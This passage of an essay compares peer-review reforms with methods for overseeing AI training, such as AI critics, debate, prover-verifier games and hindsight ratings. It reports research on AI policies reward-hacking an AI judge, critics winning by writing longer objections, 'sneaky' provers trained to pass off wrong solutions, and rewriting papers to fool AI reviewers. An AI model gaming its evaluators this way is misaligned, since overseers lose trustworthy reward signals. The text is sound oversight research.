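The proposal addresses the largest bias in the NeurIPS trial of padded reviews, which was authors' preference for reviewers who recommended acceptance. It does less about padding, because authors would rate the summary, which is easy to pad. Its length limit should help, but a reviewer could still write a good summary and thoughtful questions without checking any of the results.

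Some conferences have instead punished reviewers by rejecting their papers. CVPR, a computer vision conference, rejected 19 papers in 2025 because a senior reviewer had flagged one of the authors as a "highly irresponsible" reviewer. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, a machine-learning conference, rejected 497 papers in 2026 after catching reviewers who had used AI despite agreeing not to. ICML caught them with hidden marks in the papers, which can reveal that a reviewer gave a paper to an AI but not that a reviewer skimmed it.

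Bergstrom and Gross think paying reviewers could break the feedback loop, because a journal that received more papers could hire more help. Recent experiments with modest payments have sped up reviewing, but speed is a poor measure of success because reviewers can also finish quickly by skimming. Bergstrom and Gross add that payment might backfire if people who now review out of duty decide the fee is too low.

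The isotonic mechanism, which the statistician Weijie Su proposed in 2021, uses information that authors already have. An author who submits several papers ranks them from best to worst before seeing any reviews. The conference then replaces the review scores *y* with adjusted scores *r* that follow the author's order and stay as close as possible to the originals:

$$\min_{r}\ \sum_i (y_i - r_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_1 \ge r_2 \ge \dots \ge r_n$$

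Suppose an author ranks paper A above B and B above C, and reviewers give them 5, 7 and 3. The scores for A and B contradict the author's ranking, so the mechanism averages them, and the adjusted scores are 6, 6 and 3. Su proved that authors do best by ranking honestly if, among other conditions, reviewers' errors are random and don't favour particular papers, and each further rise in a paper's score is worth at least as much to the author as the one before.

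In 2023, ICML tested whether authors' rankings of their own papers could improve review scores, using rankings from 1,342 authors covering 2,592 papers. Scores adjusted with the rankings predicted another reviewer's score better than the original scores did. This is good evidence that the rankings reduce noise, but the other reviewer might also favor polish, so the test can't detect a bias that reviewers share.

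When reviewers share a bias, authors can also gain by ranking their papers dishonestly. Suppose paper A is sounder but paper B is better written, the author expects reviewers to give them 5 and 7 respectively, and the conference accepts papers scoring above 6.5. An honest ranking would give both papers 6, and the conference would reject both. By ranking B first, the author keeps the scores of 5 and 7 and gets B accepted. The author has then used private information to predict reviewers' tastes, so the ranking doesn't correct their bias.

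### AI help for human reviewers

AI can add reviewing capacity without giving people more work. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 covering more than 20,000 reviews, some reviewers received AI suggestions for improving their reviews, mainly by clarifying vague comments. About a quarter of them revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who didn't know which ones had been revised found them more informative. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but questioned how much substance the suggestions added.

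ICML ran a larger test of AI assistance in 2026, described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The conference randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to one of two policies. One banned reviewers from using AI. The other allowed them to use it to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the work. Reported AI use was 22.5% among reviewers under the ban and 91.5% among those allowed to use it.

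Allowing AI made almost no difference to decisions. Papers received an average score of 3.31 under one policy and 3.32 under the other. Reviews were 5% to 8% longer when AI was allowed, and the senior reviewers overseeing them rated them 0.08 higher on a five-point scale. Length explained part of that increase, as expected from the NeurIPS trial. The stable scores are reassuring for a conference worried about AI distorting its decisions, but they don't measure whether reviewers found more errors.

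### An AI review for every paper

AAAI went further for its 2026 conference and gave all 22,977 papers that reached full review an AI review alongside the human ones. The system examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in stages. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that the reviews took less than a day to produce and cost less than a dollar per paper.

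AAAI then asked authors and reviewers to rate human and AI reviews on a five-point scale. The table gives the differences in average ratings, based on 5,834 responses.

| Aspect of the review | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 points better |
| Raising points nobody had considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting better presentation | 0.54 better |
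| Suggesting better research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Containing technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Participation was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from AI. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did. Authors know their papers best, but the AI reviews also contained no scores or recommendations, so they never told an author that a paper should be rejected. Authors dislike unfavourable reviews, so this could explain part of the difference. Some respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long, though the length may have helped the thoroughness rating.

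Only 13.8% of reviewers and senior committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. About half thought it had missed something a person would probably have caught, and almost as many thought it had found something a person would have struggled to catch.

Biswas and colleagues also planted faults in published papers and checked whether the system found them. It did significantly better than a language model with a simple prompt. A test like this is much harder to pass by writing well, since the reviewer either identifies the fault or doesn't. Human reviewers can do poorly on such tests. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a leading machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw. A fair comparison would give people and the AI the same papers, because some flaws are much easier to find than others.

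### AI against experts with time to read

The human reviewers in the AAAI pilot had heavy workloads. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI with experts working under much better conditions. Their 134 human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to read a full draft paper and advise its authors before they submit it to a journal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 papers, in one version with the experts' instructions and in another with a custom prompt and web search.

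OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the reviews in pairs. It was shown each pair in both orders, and a review won only if the model chose it both times. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect judged. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that they chose the AI review 26 times out of 30.

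An AI judge might favor AI writing or long reviews regardless of quality. King and Worthington tested both explanations, and the AI reviews kept their advantage both among reviews of similar length and after an AI rewrote the human reviews in its own style. Another weakness of the main comparison was that the judge ranked the reviews without seeing the papers. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later check in which the judge had the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

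Other comparisons are less one-sided. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns human reviewers raised than an individual human review did, but most of this advantage disappeared after adjusting for length. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which people raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

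Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, repeats other critics' suspicion that the editors weren't experts in the papers' subjects. If so, the editors, who are the main human check on the AI judge, could tell that a review was thorough and constructive but might not know whether its criticisms were right. Erz also objects that an AI helped choose the dimensions on which an AI then compared the reviews, though he believes AI is excellent at reviewing papers and uses it on his own drafts.

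The count of incorrect claims measures a review's substance more directly. The AI reviews made about a third as many incorrect claims about the papers as the human reviews did, and they cited no invented sources. A reviewer can still lower this count by sticking to safe, general comments, though not by writing fluently. The best test would be whether papers improved after their authors followed the advice, but King and Worthington didn't measure that.

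If their result holds, lack of time isn't the only limit on human reviewers. These experts were well paid and told to read everything, and they still lost. Giving an overloaded reviewer a capable AI to work with may therefore improve the review more than giving them extra hours.

### Rewriting a paper to please an AI

King and Worthington tested how well AI reviews papers whose authors weren't trying to manipulate it. Baumann and colleagues tested deliberate manipulation by giving an AI model a paper's source text and an AI review of it, then asking for a rewrite that would score better without any new research. They call this "paper laundering." A single prompt raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points.

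Because the underlying research stayed the same, this directly measures how much weight AI reviewers give to presentation. It doesn't establish that they are easier to fool than people, who might also prefer the rewritten papers. The tests used GPT-5.1, which is older than either model in King and Worthington's study, and newer reviewers may be harder to fool. But the method breaks no conference rules and takes almost no effort, so authors have a strong incentive to try it on whichever model a conference uses.

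AI reviewers also make mistakes similar to each other's. In Baumann and colleagues' simulations with 60 ICLR papers, the correlation between different AI reviewers' scores was 0.49, compared with 0.15 between AI and human scores. A paper that gets a high score from one AI reviewer is therefore more likely to get a high score from the next, and adding AI reviewers removes less error than adding the same number of independent judges. The AI reviewers also reused stock questions, and one Claude-based reviewer used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

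Another of their arguments against AI reviewers is weaker. They compared scores with ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers that had both human and AI-written reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. But reviewers' scores help determine which papers a conference accepts, and most of ICLR's reviews came from people, so human scores would predict the decisions well even if they measured little besides polish.

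The two studies are compatible, because writing useful criticism and resisting manipulation are different abilities. This difference matters for one of King and Worthington's suggestions, which Turner describes. A journal could publish its official AI review prompt, and authors could revise their papers against it before submitting the final AI review with their responses. Honest authors would fix real mistakes, but anyone could also polish a paper until the AI review listed no more problems. The editor would have a second AI review from a secret prompt. That would catch tricks that work on only one prompt, but perhaps not those that exploit a weakness in the model itself.

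### Rejection without a human reader

AAAI and ICLR both left the decisions to people. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* reported that a network of academics had used AI to reject half the applications in a call for cybersecurity researchers before any person had read them. Halving the number of applications would let reviewers spend twice as long on each one left, a far bigger gain than a cap like NIH's is likely to bring.

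Reviewers don't see the applications the AI filter rejects, so they won't notice if it rejects good ones. If the remaining half impresses them, the filter may have picked the best applications or just the best written. Applicants will also learn to write for the filter, and cybersecurity researchers are better placed than most to work out how to get past it.

A funder could measure the problem by mixing a random sample of the AI's rejections with the applications that passed, and sending them to human reviewers without saying which were which. If the reviewers rated many of the rejected applications as fundable, the filter would be losing good research. The reviewers would need enough time to assess the research properly, because hurried reviewers might favor polished applications, as the filter does, and repeat its mistakes.

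## Giving raters of model outputs more checking power

Journals and funders have mostly tried to reduce the number of submissions or find more people to read them. Developers can also try to increase how much a rater verifies per minute. The rater with the 30-page contract could settle the question in seconds if someone pointed out the amendment on page 26. But the person pointing it out may be wrong, and a hurried rater has little time to check.

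### Telling raters what to look for

With a rubric, raters know in advance what to look for. If one item for a question about a contract is "applies the amendment on page 26", an answer that ignores the amendment can't earn that point with headings and a confident tone. However, someone has to read the contract to write that item.

JudgmentBench, the study of lawyers' ratings, compared scoring answers against a rubric with choosing the better of two. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, and told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality, varying such things as depth of analysis, precision and completeness. Each lawyer alternated between the two methods from task to task, and together they produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

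Choosing was faster and worked better. The lawyers picked the higher-quality answer 66.9% of the time, while that answer got the higher rubric score in only 54.2% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Yang and colleagues also combined the judgements on each task into rankings. The rankings from choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended ranking, compared with 0.15 for those from rubric scores.

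Much of this advantage may have come from length. The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers generated new versions of the weaker answers to reverse which was longer, and lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The results suggest that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' edge over chance. If that share applies to the whole study, lawyers choosing between answers of equal length would have picked the better one about 56% of the time, hardly more often than the rubrics did. The lawyers may still have had good reason to prefer longer answers, since a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions. Length may also have raised the rubric scores.

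The rubrics did poorly partly because their items rarely separated the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality on a single item, the answers scored the same about three quarters of the time. These answers differed in general quality, whereas an item like the one about page 26 is most useful when one answer is plainly wrong. Yang and colleagues also cite research in which policies trained with rubrics followed instructions better than those trained with preference-based reward models. Rubrics may therefore be useful in training even if these rubrics ranked legal work badly.

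### Critics that list an answer's faults

An AI critic reads an answer and lists its faults for the rater. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "safedir". It checked whether a file's location began with that name, so it would also have opened files from "safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out the weakness and suggested a safer check.

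Training a critic on human ratings brings back the original problem, because raters may not know whether a criticism is correct. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and could easily tell which critiques had found the bug because they knew where it was. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

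CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per example, so they weren't especially rushed. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries or the bugs were hard to spot. A longer time limit would probably have helped with only some of these problems.

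The critic also raised more false alarms than people did, reporting bugs that didn't exist and flagging trivial ones. When contractors started from the critic's draft and could delete its comments, the resulting critiques had fewer false alarms than the critic's alone, but more than critiques people wrote unaided. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more nonexistent ones. OpenAI could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

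In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

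Some of this difference probably comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some contractors may also have believed a false criticism. In the other 76% of cases, the contractor spent time on a critique that didn't reveal a serious problem. Even so, the test suggests that a first rating can miss many serious faults that a critic could find.

McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on ratings made with the critic's help because it was too expensive. They warn that a critic could remove some human biases and add consistent ones of its own, which training could then amplify.

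### Evidence works better than a verdict

More recent studies have examined what kind of help to show raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences from Gemini's answers. Unaided raters checked about 25 sentences an hour, which makes this a fairly realistic test of hurried checking.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

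Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to trust the AI too much. Showing only the search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. A quotation from a reliable source lets a hurried rater check the claim rather than adopt the AI's verdict as another ready-made answer.

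As raters improved with practice, even the evidence stopped helping them, and help that steered them towards a verdict made them less accurate. Developers would have to keep testing the assistant with their current raters, because results from the raters' first week might not hold later.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar problem with suggested answers. They gave people questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about, along with its two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the AI scored 37.7% by itself. People's accuracy improved by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The suggestions helped people copy the AI's correct answers much more than they helped them catch its mistakes.

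Splitting a question into smaller ones and asking people only about the uncertain parts raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages, where each part points the reader to a particular fact. It made no difference to how well people detected deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

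People also miss many of an AI judge's mistakes even when their task is to find them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Better displays may help. In a short, timed task in *ExCritique* (2026), participants found more of the faulty AI-written explanations with a visual tool for examining them than with a simpler tool.

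### Two models argue and a person decides

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Each model can help its case by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for a randomly chosen answer and the judge can question it. A person rating a single persuasive answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

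*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the hardest questions in QuALITY, the collection of questions about long passages. The debaters could read the story but the judges couldn't. The debaters wrote at most 900 words in total over three rounds. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two possible answers. People who have read the story get about 89% on questions of this kind, so the debates made up for most of what the judges hadn't read.

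The researchers collected 6,476 judgements in more than a thousand hours, so each still took over nine minutes on average. That is probably less than half the time it would take to read one of the stories, but three times as long as some of Google's raters had.

An important part of the design was software that checks whether a debater's quotation appears word for word in the story and labels it verified or unverified. In the contract example, one debater could quote the original notice clause, and its opponent could quote the amendment on page 26. The rater would have both decisive passages without searching for them, and would know that neither was made up.

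Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater could invent a version of the story that made its answer right. When they tested AI judges, accuracy fell if debaters could argue but not quote. Accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote, so the arguments seem to have helped the wrong side more than the right one. The software confirms only that the quoted words appear in the text, so a debater can still quote them out of context. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

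The researchers also tested optimising for persuasion by generating several versions of each argument and using the one another model rated most persuasive. This made AI judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. A single adviser became better at defending wrong answers, but in debates the side with the right answer gained more. If this also held for human judges and full training, rewarding persuasiveness would do less harm when an opponent could reply.

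### Debates about facts that people disagree on

Two later experiments used real-world claims and recorded judges' opinions before and after the discussion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The AI models had reference sources to cite, and each session took about 11 minutes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) asked people about little-known developments in science and technology, and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

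| What people judged | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about COVID-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Claims about little-known technologies | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, when a single adviser argued for a false answer to someone who had started with the right one, that person ended up wrong about half the time. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates changed a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

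The newer result is weaker than its 16-point gain makes it look. An accuracy of 57.6% is only a little better than guessing. Only about 92 people judged those debates (inferred from the percentages), so chance could explain the difference from 50%. The debate group also started about ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Debate seems to have helped people with false beliefs, but it didn't make them reliable raters.

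Combining several people's votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Debate had raised the typical judge's accuracy above 50%, the point where, by Condorcet's result, voting should start to help. Having judges discuss the question after the debate didn't improve accuracy further.

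Weaker AI judges didn't reliably benefit. When not told to adopt a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Earlier results were also mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate did better than consultancy for AI judges. But according to Carro and colleagues' summary of that work, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. Debate may therefore help a rater who hasn't read the contract more than one who has read it and is still confused.

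A growing gap in ability between raters and models could also be a problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate worked best, but every method was less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Training with a critic in the loop

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model. One copy solved a maths problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the final answer was right. If six of the judge's eight votes supported the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. Training improved the same model in both roles.

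Without a critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy on problems the policy hadn't trained on peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near that peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who can't measure correctness doesn't know when to stop training.

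This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Debate had moved the reward hacking from the solver to the critic. The limit fixed this, but it also prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. All the judges were AI models, so the experiment can't show whether a human rater would be equally vulnerable.

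### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train the model to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, partly because it solved each problem in several ways. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

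That reward used no human ratings, so hurried raters can't have caused the change. It was based on correctness, so training did not encourage clarity. In the hurried-rater model, less clarity has the same effect as less checking time.

To make solutions easier to check, the researchers set up a game between a large model and a much smaller verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using solutions from earlier rounds.
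2. The large model trains in two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

The goal is completeness and soundness, though real models achieve both only approximately. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a model of the same kind could write.

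Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful prover's solutions became easier for the contractors to judge. By the end, contractors could judge them about as well as solutions from the original model, even though the new model was much more accurate. This suggests that a small AI verifier can substitute for a hurried person, at least for school maths. But the model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

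Training was unstable when the verifier had been trained with a ten-thousandth of the large model's computing power, whereas training with a verifier of equal size led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. The method needs problems with known answers, so a developer can't apply it directly to the contract question. It also produces a model that is good at writing subtly wrong solutions. In a pilot test, contractors got worse at spotting these over successive rounds, although the researchers acknowledge flaws in the pilot's design.

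A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), trains one model only to solve problems correctly and a second to translate the solutions into a form that a less capable verifier can check. The paper reports stable training without the legibility tax. The translation also has to be faithful, because a rater can't judge the original solution from a clear explanation of a different argument.

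### Rating advice after seeing what happened

The consequences of an answer sometimes reveal its quality better than any inspection. A buyer who follows a wrong answer about a contract's notice period will find out when the contract renews for another year. That is too late to inform the rating, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences instead of waiting for them.

The experiment used a simulated shop like the one in the Machine Bullshit study, with the product specifications hidden from the customer. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the assistant immediately after the conversation. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer first decides what to buy, then learns whether the product has the required feature, and then rates the assistant. An assistant that falsely promises the feature may impress the customer during the conversation,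 but it gets a low rating once the customer learns that the product lacks it.

The researchers trained one model with each kind of feedback, then tested both on 200 people. They scored how useful the advice was by what the customer bought. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so the maximum score is 1.

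| Result for human customers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the advice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely distinguished the two assistants, even though one was much more useful. With hindsight, customers knew things they couldn't have worked out during the conversation, however long they had. Hindsight would also help raters who could find the truth but don't have time, because they wouldn't need to search for it.

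Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that the simulated outcome needn't be perfectly accurate as long as the assistant's claims can't influence it, because the assistant then gains nothing by raising the customer's hopes. But an inaccurate simulator can still reward bad advice. A simulator that missed the amendment on page 26 would show the buyer leaving the contract on time, and the wrong answer would get a high rating.

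The shop is also an unusually easy case, because a table of specifications determines the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that take a long time or several stages to unfold. Customers in the human study who bought nothing also got no new information, so they couldn't give a lower rating to an assistant that had talked them out of a good purchase. People tested the finished models, but the ratings used for training came from a larger Llama model playing the customer.

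### What software can check by itself

Software can check some answers without a rater. It can compare maths answers with known solutions, run unit tests, and check every step of a proof written in a formal language. These checks take little or no human time and aren't affected by polish, so developers can use them as rewards without the bias that comes from hurried ratings. In the debate-training experiment, Kenton and colleagues also trained a policy by checking its final answers automatically. That policy reached 77.3% accuracy, higher than either policy trained with the AI judge.

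Each kind of check covers only part of what makes an answer good:

| Automatic check | What it establishes | What it leaves to human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Known final answer | The result is correct | Whether the reasoning is sound and readable |
| Unit tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Other inputs, security and ease of maintenance |
| Formal proof checker | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what people intended, and whether it matters |
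| Quotation matching | The words appear in the source | Whether the context changes their meaning |

Tests can miss serious errors. The program that confused "safedir" with "safedir2" would pass any set of tests that didn't include a folder with a similar name. A model can learn to exploit such gaps during training, as happened in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. More tests narrow the gaps, but somebody has to think of the cases to include. A proof checker is much stricter because it covers every case within the formal statement. But if the statement leaves out a condition, a valid proof can fail to establish what was intended.

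Many tasks have no such check. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents, open-ended research, and decisions that involve trade-offs between values. For some of these, software can still do part of the work. It could confirm that every clause quoted in an answer about the contract appears there, so the rater could use the three minutes to check whether a later page changes any of those clauses.

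## Which review designs would work in feedback-based training

Journals and funders designed caps, fees and lotteries for people who choose what to submit. A model doesn't choose what to submit during training, so a design that relieves overloaded reviewers may not improve a model trained on hurried ratings.

### How a policy differs from an author

Authors hold back weak papers because submitting takes time and delays publication elsewhere. This self-screening can be very powerful in Bergstrom and Gross's model. If authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try as many elite journals as they like, only those with the best papers submit, and they keep submitting until a journal accepts them. Reviewers then serve only to reject papers often enough to deter everyone else.

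A policy loses nothing by submitting an answer. If authors in the model also lost nothing by submitting, they would all submit, however accurate the reviewers were. A policy will withhold a doubtful answer only if training rewards it for doing so.

A policy also gets far more feedback than a human author, who has only a few review decisions a year to learn from. A training run can score thousands of the policy's answers and adjust the policy after every batch, so even reviewers' slight preference for long introductions can shape its writing.

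The scores used in training come from a reward model, which generalises from a limited number of ratings. If it learns to overrate headings, it does so in every answer it scores, whereas a peer reviewer who overrates a paper affects only that paper. Corrections also generalise, so twenty minutes spent checking one answer can make the scores more accurate for answers that no person ever reads. This makes careful checking more valuable in training than in peer review.

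A useful test of each design is whether it changes the ratio of surface weight to substance weight. In the worked model of a hurried rater, the ratio is 5 after two minutes of checking and 0.5 after twenty.

### Lotteries and extra raters

Suppose a developer imitates a funding lottery by replacing half of the rewards with random numbers. Any improvement in an answer then raises its reward by half as much, on average. The 2-minute raters' weight on polish falls from 0.45 to about 0.23, and their weight on substance falls from 0.09 to about 0.045, so polish still counts five times as much as substance.

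Drawing lots only among middling answers doesn't help either. Polish and substance both affect the reward through the rater's overall score, so any rule that converts this score into a reward scales their effects by the same amount. This includes thresholds, rankings and a fixed reward for every answer. Weakening the reward can still make sense when the ratings are poor, but a developer can do that by scaling it down, without adding noise.

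Hiring more hurried raters and averaging their verdicts reduces noise but leaves the ratio at 5. Distributed review, which adds reviewers as submissions grow, would have the same limitation in training unless each rater also got more time.

Dividing the checking among raters works better. The 30-page contract takes about 50 minutes to read, so 25 raters with two minutes each could read all of it. If they report what they find to one person, who then rates the answers, the rating reflects 50 minutes of checking. In the worked model, the ratio falls to 0.2. This argument rests on the model, though, and real documents are harder to divide, because the rater who gets page 26 has to realise that a sentence there changes a clause on a page somebody else is reading.

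### Long checks on a few answers

A developer who can't give every rater more time could give it to some of them. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design*, propose something similar for peer review. An AI system would check whether reviewers' claims fit the paper, and people would recheck a random 10% of its checks. They suggest this as a pilot and have no results yet.

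The worked model gives a rough idea of how such audits could affect training. The table is based on the assumption that the reward model learns the average of the raters' weights and can detect both polish and substance.

| How the developer uses rating time | Average minutes per answer | Weight on polish | Weight on substance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on every answer | 2 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 5 |
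| 20 minutes on 10% of answers, 2 minutes on the rest | 3.8 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 3.3 |
| 3.8 minutes on every answer | 3.8 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 2.6 |
| 20 minutes on 10%, 2 minutes on the rest, with each audit counting ten times | 3.8 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 1.1 |
| 20 minutes on 10%, no ratings of the rest | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

If the developer simply adds audits to the pool, they take up more than half of the rating time but supply only a tenth of the ratings, so spreading the same time evenly across all ratings would work better. Counting each audit ten times makes the audits much more useful.

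Dropping the hurried ratings altogether gives the best ratio and takes no more time than the original design. This is the training counterpart of a cap on submissions. It is easier to justify than a cap on grant applications because no author loses out when an answer goes unrated, and the reward model can still score that answer.

The main drawback of the last design is that it produces fewer ratings, only 1,000 for 10,000 answers. In the worked model, this loses no information about substance, because one 20-minute check is as informative as ten 2-minute checks. But a real reward model has to score answers on many subjects, and 1,000 ratings cover fewer subjects than 10,000 do.

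Counting each audit ten times also makes the result noisier, because a few ratings then have a large influence on it. If all the ratings are equally noisy, 10,000 ratings weighted this way are only about as reliable as 3,300 with equal weights. Noise matters more here than in a one-off average because the reward model's random errors become fixed once the developer has fitted it, and the policy can learn to exploit them too.

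### Correcting cheap labels with trusted ones

Experiments on preference training have tested a more efficient way to use a small number of trusted labels. A developer collects cheap labels for every answer and trusted labels for a few. The developer then compares the two kinds of label on those few answers to learn what errors the cheap labels contain, and uses this to correct the training signal from the other answers.

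A full correction removes the bias on average but makes training noisy when trusted labels are scarce. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore apply only part of it. If cheap labels are plentiful, the best share of the correction to apply is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

Here *B* is the size of the quick labels' bias, *n* is the number of trusted labels in a training batch, and *S* measures the noise in each trusted label that the quick labels don't help predict. If *S* is 100 times *B*², the developer should apply half of the correction with 100 trusted labels and nine tenths with 900. If the quick labels are the 2-minute ratings and the trusted labels are the 20-minute audits, applying half of the correction reduces the ratio of polish to substance from 5 to about 1.2, and applying nine tenths reduces it to about 0.6.

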